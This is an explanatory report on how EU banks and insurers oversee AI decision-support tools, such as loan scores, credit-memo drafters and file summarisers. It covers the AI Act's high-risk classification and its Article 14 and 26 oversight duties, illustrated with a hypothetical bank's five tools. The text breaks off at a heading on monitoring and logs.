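# Human oversight of AI decision-support tools in regulated financial firms

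## What does it mean for a person to oversee an AI tool in a financial firm?

In a bank, insurer or investment firm, human oversight of AI means that a member of staff checks what an AI system produces and can stop the firm from acting on it. The systems discussed here are decision-support tools, whose output informs a judgement that a person makes or approves. For example, a tool may score a loan applicant or condense a long file into a page. A person still signs off on the result, and legislators and financial supervisors have written rules about who that person should be and how much they need to know before they sign.

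AI tools are now common in financial firms. The European Banking Authority's *Nearly all EU banks use AI, tokenisation is gaining momentum* (2026) reports that 99% of banks in the EU and the wider European Economic Area use AI, up 26 percentage points since 2023. In the UK, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in October 2026 that found 86% of financial firms use AI, as Jakubowski reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). Neither figure measures how much firms rely on AI in their decisions, because both count a bank where one department is trying out a chatbot the same as a bank whose loan officers read a score before every decision.

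The person who has to judge a model's output is also now less likely to be someone who builds models. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), a member of the European Central Bank (ECB) Supervisory Board, described how AI has spread from specialist modelling teams into IT operations, legal and document work, and customer-facing work.

### From data to a recorded decision

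Suppose a customer asks a bank for a €15,000 loan. The bank gathers the application form, proof of income, a credit bureau report and perhaps two years of current-account history. A model uses this data to estimate the chance that the customer will default within a year, say 4%. Software compares that number with cut-offs from the bank's credit policy and shows a loan officer the result, often as a grade or a colour, next to the few factors that most affected the estimate.

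The loan officer is the reviewer. They read the tool's result, may check the payslips, and decide whether to accept the application, refuse it or offer different terms. Someone with authority to commit the bank's money then approves the decision. For a small loan, that may well be the same officer; for a large one, it is more likely to be a senior colleague or a committee. Finally, the bank records what the tool produced, who decided and why, so that an auditor, a supervisor or a court can reconstruct the case later.

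Other people have shaped the outcome before the officer sees it. One team chose the past loans used to train the model, and another set the cut-offs. If the credit policy is to show every estimate under 5% in green, customers at 4.9% and 0.5% may look the same on the screen.

Overseeing a case and overseeing a tool are separate jobs. The officer who reviews one application can notice a wrong income figure, but not that the model underrates seasonal workers in general, because that pattern only shows up across thousands of cases. The analysts who monitor the totals can see the pattern, but they never meet an applicant. Their work is part of model risk management, the controls a bank uses to develop, test, limit and monitor its quantitative models. One such control is to freeze the model after deployment, so that its scoring rule changes only when staff release a new version. *AI's impact on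 banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that the ECB and national supervisors held with 13 banks, none of which let a model keep learning after deployment.

When this many people are involved in one decision, it can become unclear who is accountable for it. Machado named this as a recurring concern, with responsibility split across IT, data science, business lines and control functions and no clear framework for accountability. The supervisors hold that a bank remains as responsible for a decision as it would be without the tool.

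### In the loop, on the loop

Human-in-the-loop means that a person must act before an output takes effect. Human-on-the-loop means that the system acts while a person monitors it and can step in. The loan example is human-in-the-loop, because no money leaves the bank without the officer. A fraud filter that blocks suspicious card payments by itself is human-on-the-loop. It would keep blocking payments after the investigator went home, and the investigator would find the alerts the next morning.

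An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the tool's output. A loan officer, for example, may grant a loan despite an unfavourable score or refuse one despite a favourable score. For a person on the loop, an override often means undoing something the tool has already done, such as releasing a blocked payment. Some actions are easy to undo, but reversing a completed trade can be expensive because the dealer has to trade again at the current price.

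Neither phrase describes how carefully the person checks the tool's output. An officer who approves 200 cases a day that the tool has marked green is in the loop by definition, even if they would have approved anything. People tend to follow a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. Experiments can measure how strong this bias is among people who make financial decisions.

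Banks also interpret "human in the loop" differently. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), a set of slides on the same 13 banks, reports that AI supports human decisions in credit scoring, with an exception for small retail loans, which banks "sometimes" automate according to one slide and "often" according to another. Several banks reported more human involvement for larger or more complex loans. In some cases, though, "human in the loop" meant only that an employee would explain the credit decision to a customer who asked. Under the definitions above, that is no loop at all, because nobody acts before the decision takes effect or watches it being made.

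This evidence is limited because the banks described their own practices, and the supervisors picked them because they already used AI for scoring or fraud detection. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising to the whole sector. The evidence is still enough to show that a bank that says it "keeps a human in the loop" needs to be asked what that human does, and when.

### Five tools in one bank

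An invented bank somewhere in the EU will serve as the running example. It has five decision-support tools.

- Tool A scores consumer loan applications. It is the model from the €15,000 loan: a large set of decision trees that learned from past loans, whose output a loan officer reads before deciding.
- Tool B drafts a credit memo on a limited company that wants to borrow. A language model reads the accounts and the business plan, writes the memo that a credit analyst used to write, and ends with a recommendation on whether to lend. A credit committee decides.
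- Tool C monitors existing borrowers, both people and companies, for early signs of trouble, such as a shrinking account balance or a late instalment. It sends a warning to the employee who manages the account.
- Tool D recommends trades to the treasury, the department that looks after the bank's own cash, funding and interest-rate risk. A dealer decides whether to place the order.
- Tool E summarises consumer loan files. It gives no score and no recommendation. A loan officer reads one page in place of sixty.

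The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) lists credit scoring, risk modelling and document summaries among banks' uses of AI. The technology differs from tool to tool. No bank in the ECB workshops, held between May and August 2025, used generative AI (the kind that writes text) for credit scoring. The banks cited development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness, and kept to established machine learning. Yet nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks now use generative AI for some purpose, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Even if a bank doesn't use generative AI for credit scoring, the technology can still influence its credit decisions through a summary like tool E's.

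Tool D, like most of its real counterparts, only makes recommendations. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times on the October survey of UK firms, reports that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal over several steps, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs are among the institutions that do not let AI make trading decisions on its own.

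Who built a tool matters as well as what it does. Under EU law, a firm is the provider of an AI system if it develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A firm that uses the system under its own authority is the deployer. If the bank built tool A for itself, it is both. If it bought tool E from a software company and uses it as sold, it is only the deployer, and it relies on the seller for much of what it knows about the tool's weaknesses. According to 凤凰网's report on the same UK survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety.

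### Two meanings of "internal"

Bankers often describe a tool as "for internal use only". This can mean that only staff see the output, or that the decision has its effects inside the firm, on the bank's own money, capital or procedures.

All five tools are internal in the sense that only staff see their output, but four of them can still affect customers. A customer's application can fail because of tool A's score, and a customer can be affected when tool E's summary leaves out the new job that explained a gap in income. Tool D directly affects only the bank, which bears the loss if a dealer follows a bad recommendation.

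Tools B and C are harder to classify. Tool B's decision affects a company, which is an outsider but not a consumer, though the owner of a small company has often guaranteed the loan with their own house. Tool C's classification depends on what the bank does with the warning. If the bank sets aside more money against a possible loss, the borrower may never know, but if it cuts the borrower's overdraft, the warning has affected someone outside the bank.

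The EU's AI Act classifies tools by the use for which the provider designs them (their "intended purpose"), not by who sees their output. It would therefore be a legal mistake for a firm to assume that a tool seen only by staff affects only the firm and so can have lighter controls.

### Four layers of rules

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) applies to AI systems in every industry. Its strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems, most of which are classified as high-risk because Annex III lists their intended purpose. Data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation, governs what a firm may do with information about people, including some automated decisions about them. Financial law covers a bank's capital, management and consumer lending and, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, its computer systems and their suppliers. Supervisory guidance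 sets out how authorities expect firms to meet these legal duties. For example, the European Banking Authority's guidelines on internal governance place ultimate responsibility on the bank's management body.

These layers apply cumulatively, and different authorities may examine the same tool for different reasons. In an opinion on a draft EU regulation, the ECB (2026) said that it does not need to apply the AI Act when it supervises banks. An ECB inspector reviewing tool A will therefore ask about governance, data and model risk. Market surveillance authorities in each member state check compliance with the AI Act, and satisfying them does not automatically satisfy the ECB, or vice versa.

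### When the AI Act's duties begin

The AI Act takes effect in stages. The stage that matters most to banks, the high-risk duties, was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed it. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
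| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices; the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, without the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I, which concerns regulated products |

The relevant date for a lender's tools is 2 December 2027. Legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission had wanted the duties to start only after it decided that the standards and compliance tools were available. Parliament and Council rejected that in favour of fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations, explains. A bank can now plan for a known date, but the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

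The Act also exempts a high-risk system from its high-risk duties if a firm put it into service before 2 December 2027, unless the design changes significantly on or after that date. Tool A could therefore stay exempt for years. It is hard to say how many, because lenders refit their scores as customers and the economy change, and a refit may or may not count as a significant design change.

One duty already applies to all five tools, whatever their risk class. Under Article 4, providers and deployers must take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate and use their systems, taking into account what those staff already know and whom the firm uses the tool on. The European Union softened this article in the same amendment, so firms no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Until December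 2027, most of the binding rules for the loan officer using tool A's score therefore come from data protection and financial law, as they did before the AI Act.

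## Which tools used inside a financial firm are high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act classifies a tool by its intended purpose, so tool A, the consumer loan score, is high-risk, and tool D, the treasury tool, is not. Tools B and C are also not high-risk as long as the bank limits them to certain uses. Tool E, the summariser of consumer loan files, is harder to classify.

To classify a tool, the provider works through four questions that follow from Article 6:

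1. Is it an AI system, meaning software that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations?
2. Does its intended purpose include a use that Annex III lists?
3. If so, does it perform only a minor task of a kind that Article 6(3) exempts?
4. Does it profile people? If it does, the exemption is unavailable.

Annex III has two entries written for finance. Point 5(b) covers systems used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies) or establish their credit score, except systems used to detect financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. According to Recital 58, part of the Act's preamble, such systems can determine whether someone gets access to money, housing or insurance, and can discriminate. The annex is a complete list, so a tool whose purpose is not on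 it is not high-risk merely because its mistakes would be costly.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, dated 19 May 2026, gives the most detailed interpretation of these provisions. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a privacy-software vendor, reports that the Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final version had not appeared by early December.

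### Why a human reviewer does not change the class

Tool A, which estimates whether a loan applicant will repay, would be high-risk whether or not anyone reviews its score. The European Commission reasons that only a tool's intended purpose counts, and that a reviewer cannot change that purpose. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If having a reviewer could take a system out of that category, a firm could avoid the Act's oversight standards by promising oversight of its own design.

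For the same reason, a tool that only staff see can be high-risk. So can a tool run by a firm that doesn't make the decision. For example, a credit agency's scoring system is high-risk even though the agency only passes the scores on to lenders, landlords or phone companies.

Human involvement can help to show that a tool's task is minor, for example because the tool only tidies up a text that a person has already finished. But a provider cannot obtain the exemption just by requiring a person to approve each output.

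Under Article 3(12), a tool's intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of that use. A bank that builds a tool for itself has no sales material, so its internal documentation matters most. The bank has to determine the tool's risk class before the tool goes live.

Language models complicate this because one product can do many jobs. Suppose a software company sells the bank an assistant for "any office task". In the draft's general principles, the European Commission takes the view that a product's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. A clause in the terms of service that forbids credit scoring is not enough to exclude that use if the sales presentation shows a loan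 officer using the assistant to assess an applicant.

Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the provider's obligations. A bank that bought the assistant for drafting emails would become a provider if it then told its loan officers to ask the assistant whether applicants could afford their loans.

### People, companies and the cases in between

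Tool B is not high-risk, even though it gives the credit committee a direct answer on whether to lend to a company. Point 5(b) concerns natural persons, and the European Commission confirms that it does not cover a tool intended only for assessing companies. If the provider also intends the tool for assessing people, point 5(b) covers the whole tool, even if people make up a small part of its work. The documentation for tool B should therefore state that it is for legal entities only.

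If the owner guarantees the loan, the bank will want to know what the guarantee is worth. The Commission says that assessing an owner who backs a company loan does not bring the tool within point 5(b), because the company is the primary beneficiary of the credit. But the same example keeps company-credit tools outside point 5(b) only if the provider does not intend them to evaluate the personal finances of natural persons. Tool B does evaluate them if it looks at the owner's salary, house and other debts. The statement about owners is more specific and is probably the better guide. A court might not follow it, though, because point 5(b) refers to the creditworthiness of natural persons and makes no exception based on who benefits from the loan.

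Tools that score sole traders are even harder to classify. The Commission writes that sole traders count as natural persons, even in their commercial activity. Yet in its example of a credit score for the owner of a small business that is not a legal entity, it concludes that the tool does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. For a baker who trades under their own name, the bakery's takings are personal income, and their savings are usually at risk if the bakery cannot pay. The two statements are compatible only if the classification depends on the kind of data used, regardless of who owes the money, and Annex III contains no such test. Until the Commission clarifies this, a bank that scores sole traders would be safer treating the tool as high-risk, and it has little choice if the tool also uses data from the trader's private account.

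### Which credit, and which part of the lending process

Point 5 of Annex III covers access to essential services, according to its heading, and the European Commission uses that heading to narrow point 5(b). The Commission treats loans, mortgages, bank accounts, payment services and extensions of a credit line or card limit as essential. It excludes the purchase of shares, margin trading (borrowing against securities to invest), premium credit cards and "special loans, such as leisure/travel loans".

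The customer in the running example might want the €15,000 for a new boiler or a long holiday. Tool A scores applications for both, and a system that covers both essential and non-essential credit is high-risk. A lender that only finances travel could use an identical model and stay outside the category if it could show the authority that the model had no other intended use. This is odd, because the holidaymaker's data and the risk of discrimination are the same in both cases, and the wording of point 5(b) does not distinguish between kinds of loan.

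Other tools in the lending process fall outside point 5(b) because they do not evaluate the borrower. A tool that only sets the interest rate is outside, even if it uses a credit score as an input, but a single system that both assesses the borrower and sets the rate is high-risk. A tool that values a flat offered as security is outside as long as it assesses only the flat. Tools that explain the application form to customers or handle complaints after a refusal are also outside.

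The exception in point 5(b) covers a fraud tool only if detecting fraud is its main purpose. Software that spots forged payslips qualifies, for example, even if the lender later uses the result in its credit assessment. The exception does not cover anti-money-laundering systems, because the Commission does not regard money laundering as financial fraud. Such systems are rarely high-risk under point 5(b) anyway, because they fall under it only if the provider also intends them for judging creditworthiness and links them to that function.

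Whether tool C, which warns of trouble among existing borrowers, is high-risk depends on how the bank uses its warnings. The Commission excludes systems intended "solely for monitoring credit exposures for internal prudential purposes" after the bank has granted the credit, and expressly includes early warnings of default in that exclusion. If the bank uses the warnings to help decide how much to set aside for losses, tool C is not high-risk. But the Commission also lists the extension of a credit line as an essential service. If account managers are required to consult tool C before they raise or renew a customer's overdraft, the tool is no longer solely for monitoring, because it evaluates a person's creditworthiness for a new decision. To keep tool C within the exclusion, the bank has to limit the tool's stated purpose to internal prudential monitoring and use it only for that.

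Tool D raises none of these questions, because it evaluates no natural person and corresponds to no entry in Annex III.

### Life and health insurance

Although point 5(c) refers to risk assessment "and" pricing, the European Commission considers either one sufficient. A tool that only sets health insurance premiums is therefore high-risk, unlike a tool that only sets interest rates on loans. This includes tools that set premiums for groups. One of the draft's examples is a system that predicts a risk group's yearly medical costs and uses the prediction to set a premium for its members.

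The high-risk category for insurance covers private long-term care insurance, as well as personal pension products insofar as they can significantly affect someone's livelihood in old age. It excludes car and home insurance and insurance-based investment products. A bank that assesses mortgage customers for credit life insurance, which pays off a loan if the borrower dies, may have a high-risk insurance tool as well as a high-risk credit score.

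Claims-handling tools fall outside the high-risk category for insurance, because checking whether a claim is valid and how much to pay is neither risk assessment nor pricing. The Commission acknowledges that the outcome can affect the benefit a customer gets from the insurance. A sick person whose insurer wrongly rejects a claim may well be worse off than one who pays too high a premium, so the exclusion does not mean that claims tools are harmless. Tools for designing new products also fall outside the category if they do not assess or price individual cases.

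Point 5(c) has no exception for fraud detection. Adding a fraud feature to an underwriting tool does not change the tool's class. The feature falls outside point 5(c) only if it amounts to a separate system.

### Capital models

An internal ratings-based (IRB) model is a bank's own model, approved by its supervisor, for calculating the capital it must hold against loans. Under Recital 58, AI systems used to calculate capital requirements under EU law should not count as high-risk. However, the European Commission considers an IRB model high-risk if the bank also intends to use it to evaluate individual borrowers, whatever the model's main purpose.

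Banking law makes it likely that a bank will use the same system to calculate capital and approve credit. Under the "use test" in Article 144 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank may base its capital on its own ratings only if those ratings also play an essential part in approving credit and managing risk. The test is meant to stop a bank from keeping one set of estimates for its supervisor and another for its real decisions. The Commission accepts that the use test does not by itself make a capital model high-risk, so the classification depends on whether the bank uses one system for both purposes or two separate ones.

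Suppose the IRB capital model estimates the loan applicant's chance of default at 4%. If the loan officer sees that estimate as tool A's score, one system serves both purposes and is high-risk. If tool A is a separate system that combines the 4% with other information, only tool A is high-risk. The same is true if the IRB model instead takes tool A's score as an input.

This is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, in which the Commission treats several AI systems as one if they form part of a larger system and their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. This prevents firms from avoiding the rules by splitting a tool into pieces. A capital model whose estimate feeds a loan score seems to fit this description. The Commission leaves the boundary to be decided case by case, based on each system's components, objectives, inputs, outputs and interfaces. A bank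 that relies on having two separate systems will need to document where one ends and the other begins.

Until its supervisor approves a change to an approved IRB model, a bank can try out the change in a test environment without putting a new system into service. For credit scores within the IRB approach, the Commission considers banking law's existing definition of a material model change relevant to whether an older system has changed significantly in design and so lost its transitional protection.

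### The four exempt kinds of task

If a tool falls within point 5(b) or 5(c), its provider can still try to show that it is exempt because it performs only a minor task. Article 6(3) lists four kinds of minor task, and the tool needs to fit only one. The provider does not have to prove separately that the tool is harmless. However, the European Commission insists on reading the exemption narrowly because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. The Commission also interprets all four kinds in light of whether the tool materially influences the decision. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in its summary, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), that the exemption could be narrower than many providers anticipate.

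A narrow procedural task changes the form or order of information without judging it. The Commission's examples include sorting school applications by grade and filing visa documents into fixed folders. By analogy, software that sorts a loan applicant's uploads into payslips, bank statements and identity documents should count as one. It would not if it scored the documents or marked some as more useful than others.

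A tool may also improve the result of work that a person has completed. If a loan officer has refused an application and written out the reasons, a program can correct the language or flag a contradiction, but it must not arrive at a materially different result. A program that rereads the file and proposes granting the loan goes beyond improving the result because it reviews the decision itself.

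The exemption for detecting decision-making patterns covers tools that compare finished decisions with earlier ones. A bank could use one to find that a branch has begun to refuse far more self-employed applicants than it used to. The tool may prompt someone to reconsider a decision, but that person must properly review everything that went into the original assessment. The tool must not propose outcomes for live cases. If it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the loan officers, it profiles them and loses the exemption, just as it would if it profiled customers.

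Lastly, Article 6(3) exempts preparatory tasks, such as searching and indexing, which come before the assessment and have very little effect on it. A tool that shows a loan officer the bank's policy on seasonal income is preparatory because the officer still has to work out what the policy means for the applicant. The Commission excludes from this exemption any tool intended to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, such as "recommend refusal", even if the officer is free to disagree. An officer who starts from a recommendation has to find a reason to depart from it, rather than form a view from the policy.

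The draft also describes a preparatory output as a "general input or factor", which could exclude any tool that handles the facts of an individual case. AFME, a trade association for over 150 banks and other market participants, objects to this. Its *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-risk AI* (2026) asks the Commission to count tools as preparatory if they retrieve case-specific data or identify missing documents but do not evaluate, rank or recommend. This seems right, because several tools that the Commission exempts in its own examples work on individual files.

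### Why profiling leaves little room in consumer credit

Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A consumer credit score uses personal data to predict whether someone will repay, so it is profiling almost by definition. Under Article 6(3), a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so Tool A could not be exempt, however small a part its score played in the final decision.

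In consumer credit, software that handles personal data without evaluating anyone can remain exempt. The European Commission accepts that processing personal data is profiling only if it involves some prediction, assessment or judgement about the person. For example, software that reads the salary from a payslip is not profiling the applicant, but it would be if it concluded from the payslip that the applicant was a poor risk.

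AFME wants a looser test that counts profiling only if it materially influences an individual decision. The Commission could hardly grant this through guidelines, since the Act bars the exemption for all profiling. AFME has a stronger case for asking the Commission to confirm that tools which only extract, validate or organise financial information may still be exempt. This follows from the definition of profiling, and confirming it would help providers of document software.

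### The hard case: a summary of the loan file

In the draft's entry on public benefits, point 5(a), the European Commission considers a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits. The Commission places that tool within the listed use because the handler bases the decision on the summary. The draft has no example of a lending tool that only summarises a file, as tool E does, but by the same reasoning tool E is within point 5(b) and needs an exemption.

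The Commission exempts the medical summariser as both procedural and preparatory, because the tool only summarises what is in the reports and the case handler must review the relevant information in them before deciding. It also exempts a tool that transcribes and summarises a conversation with an applicant, because the case handler was present and can check the summary. The credit part of the draft gives no examples of exempted tools. The draft's examples are not exhaustive, so tool E could still be exempt, but its provider has to argue for this by analogy.

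The analogy fails for tool E as the bank now uses it, because the loan officer reads the summary instead of the file. The officer cannot notice what the summary omits, and an omitted fact may decide the case. The bank could bring tool E closer to the exempt examples by linking each statement to its source page and requiring officers to read the payslips and credit report before they decide, but the tool would then save less time.

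The wording of the summary also affects whether the tool can be exempt. "Monthly income fell from €3,100 to €2,400 in March" reports a fact from the file, but "The applicant's income is unstable" evaluates the applicant's economic situation, which is profiling and rules out any exemption. A language model can produce either sentence from the same payslips, so the provider would have to design the tool to avoid the second and test whether it does. Even a factual summary involves some selection, and the Commission denies the procedural exemption to tools that sort information into useful and less useful. The Commission does not explain how the medical summariser avoids this problem.

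If the bank adds a question box to tool E, two of the Commission's chatbot examples become relevant. A chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age is exempt if the handler also reviews the information, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's case is high-risk. For a loan officer, asking how long the applicant has worked for their employer would be like the first example, and asking whether the applicant's income satisfies the bank's lending rules would be like the second.

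Tool E can also lose an exemption because of its connection to tool A. If the bank builds both into one system, and the summary and the score together materially influence the decision, the Commission would treat the combination as high-risk. An exemption is easier to defend if the bank keeps the tools separable and feeds no summary into the score.

Under the current draft, tool E as described is more likely high-risk than exempt. A version that reports only facts, stays separate from the score and is used by officers who also read the key documents would have a good case for exemption. AFME has asked the Commission to add an example that would settle much of this question. The example is an assistant that retrieves documents, extracts facts, identifies missing items and drafts a non-binding credit memo, without scoring the applicant or recommending a decision. The proposal includes human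 review of the memo but does not require the reviewer to return to the underlying file, which is the safeguard that the Commission's own summariser example depends on.

### Who classifies the tool and who checks

The provider classifies its own system. If the bank bought tool E, the seller classifies it and has a commercial interest in finding that it is not high-risk. A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before the tool goes into service and register the tool in an EU database. The European Commission expects the document to state the tool's intended purpose, its Annex III use, the kind of exempt task it performs and why it does not profile anyone. The Commission also encourages deployers to look up the tool in the database before they buy it. Tool D needs no such entry because it is outside Annex III.

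A market surveillance authority can ask for the assessment at any time and order corrections. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

### What critics want changed

Banks mainly worry that the high-risk category will expand to include tools they consider harmless. AFME objects that the Commission would classify general-purpose assistants by what they can do, when the Act refers to what the provider intends. It argues that a product should not be presumed to be for credit scoring just because its provider hasn't excluded that use. The Commission can answer that the legal definition of intended purpose includes sales material, so a company that advertises an assistant for everything has described its purpose broadly. That answer is convincing for a product whose marketing features lending, but less so for one whose documents never mention it.

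AFME also fears that the rule on combined systems will make text recognition and translation software high-risk whenever it forms part of a credit process. Under the draft, procedural functions can still be exempt if they are genuinely separable from the high-risk system and do not "structure or feed outputs" that materially influence a case. Text recognition may fail the second condition because its purpose is to feed its output into the next step. AFME proposes testing whether the individual component contributes directly and materially to the decision. This would keep text recognition out of the high-risk category, but it could also let a provider divide a credit score into parts that each look unimportant.

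Civil-society critics think the draft already exempts too many systems. CADE Project's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* summarises the response of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, which argues that some of the examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can remove a system from the high-risk category. The organisation also wants the draft to give more weight to automation bias. The medical summariser is open to this criticism because the Commission exempts it partly on the grounds that a case handler must check the reports, despite stating that adding a reviewer does not change a tool's class. The Commission could reply that the handler's work shows how limited the tool's task is, but this assumes that the handler reads the reports, which the provider cannot ensure.

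The two sides also disagree about older scoring methods. Many lenders use logistic regression, a statistical formula that adds up weighted facts about an applicant and converts the total into a probability. AFME argues that fixed models of this kind are transparent and under full human control, and should not count as AI systems, or at least not as high-risk ones. It cites an ECB opinion that highly explainable models should not be high-risk solely because of their use. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe replies that such models can still seriously affect people's rights when lenders use them for credit scoring. An explainable score makes a reviewer's job easier, but a refusal affects the applicant just as much, and Annex III classifies systems by their use. The banks' better argument is that a fixed formula does not "infer" anything and so is not an AI system at all. Tool A uses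 decision trees, so an exception for simple formulas would not cover it.

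## What must a firm do to oversee a high-risk tool?

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk tool to build it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer to find suitable people, train them and let them act. The bank built and uses tool A, its consumer loan score, so it has both sets of duties. These duties start on 2 December 2027, but they don't apply to a version of tool A from before that date until the bank significantly changes its design.

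### Designing a tool that people can oversee

Article 14 first requires a high-risk system to be designed with an interface and other features that let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. If tool A showed loan officers only a red or green light, the bank would struggle to argue that they could oversee it, however experienced they were, because they would lack the information they needed.

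Under the second paragraph of Article 14, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank's own losses are not among these risks. Tool A scoring women lower than men with the same finances is the kind of harm the article covers, whereas defaults caused by overly generous scores are a matter for prudential supervision. This affects how a bank should allocate its reviewers' time. Several banks in the ECB's 2025 workshops involved people more in larger loans, which makes sense for limiting losses. But wrongly refusing someone a €2,000 loan may hurt them more than wrongly refusing a wealthy applicant a €200,000 loan.

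Oversight must also address misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For tool A, officers might treat green as an approval, or use the tool to score a kind of customer missing from its training data.

Under the third paragraph, the measures must match the tool's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the tool where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of tool A could have the software display the payslips beside the score, and could tell the credit department to have a second officer re-examine a sample of refusals. Because the provider identifies both kinds of measure, it has some say in how its customers organise their loan departments. It also has a commercial reason to keep the list of measures short, because a tool that needs a lot of supervision is harder to sell.

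The fourth paragraph lists what the tool must enable its overseers to do. The right-hand column below applies each item to tool A, but the Act does not require these solutions.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | A way to provide it for tool A |
|---|---|
| Understand the tool's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Analysts compare predicted with actual defaults for different groups of customers |
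| Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes past cases in which the score was badly wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows "4% chance of default within a year" and the main factors, with or without a colour |
| Decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An officer can assess an applicant without the score, or grant a loan marked red |
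| Intervene in the tool or stop it | A named manager can switch the score off |

The list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple tool may need less. The wording also does not require one person to have all five abilities. A bank could reasonably give loan officers the power to override and have analysts spot anomalies, as long as someone has each ability and the two groups talk to each other.

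Article 14 specifically mentions automation bias in tools that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which describes tool A almost exactly. To address this bias, the provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of it, and nobody has to show that awareness leads them to resist it.

The power to override can also be weaker in practice than on paper. If an officer can accept the score with one click but needs half an hour to write a page of reasons and get a manager's signature to depart from it, busy officers will mostly accept it. The bank will then find it harder to claim that the design enables them to override the score. Recording reasons is still sensible, and Article 14 does not forbid it.

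The firm also needs to plan how to stop the tool, because the system must come to a halt in a "safe state". That idea is easier to apply to a machine than to a credit score. If the bank's software treats a missing score as a refusal, the bank would refuse every applicant once it switched off tool A. It would be safer to send applications to officers for manual assessment, but the bank would then need enough officers who still know how to do one.

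### No general duty to approve each output

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output before it takes effect, so both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop arrangements can satisfy it. Under this article alone, tool A could grant and refuse loans by itself while staff monitored it and intervened when needed, but the bank would need stronger safeguards to match the tool's greater autonomy. Data protection law may still prohibit this arrangement.

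However, a provider can impose a duty to approve through its instructions for use, which explain what the system is for and how to oversee it. Article 26 obliges deployers of high-risk systems to follow these instructions. If a vendor's instructions require an officer to review every refusal, its customers must arrange that. A bank that builds its own scoring tool writes its own instructions, so it can choose whether to include this rule.

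Article 14(5) requires a two-person check only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The rule does not cover credit scores or a banking app that only checks whether a customer's selfie matches their passport, which Annex III treats as verification rather than identification. When two people sign off on a large loan, they do so because of the bank's credit policy or financial law.

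### The people and the data

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not define these terms or set a qualification, minimum hours of training or maximum number of cases, but a firm can still fail to meet them. An officer who handles 200 applications in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Even if that officer is competent and well trained, the bank is probably not providing the necessary support, if support includes time. An officer whose manager routinely reverses their overrides lacks authority, even if the job description grants it.

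This duty is stricter than the AI literacy duty, which the Digital Omnibus on AI softened without changing Article 26(2). Offering suitable training may be enough to satisfy the Act for tool B or tool D, but the overseers of tool A must actually be competent. The bank can decide whether they sit in branches or in a central team, since Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources.

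Deployers must also ensure, as far as they control the input data, that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's intended purpose. Tool A reads two years of current-account history, so a customer who moved their salary to the bank six months ago may look as if they had no income before that. The bank chose to collect this data, so it has to notice and address the problem, perhaps by asking for statements from the old account. It has less control over errors in the credit bureau's report, though an officer who spots one should not rely on it.

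### Monitoring, logs and notice to applicants

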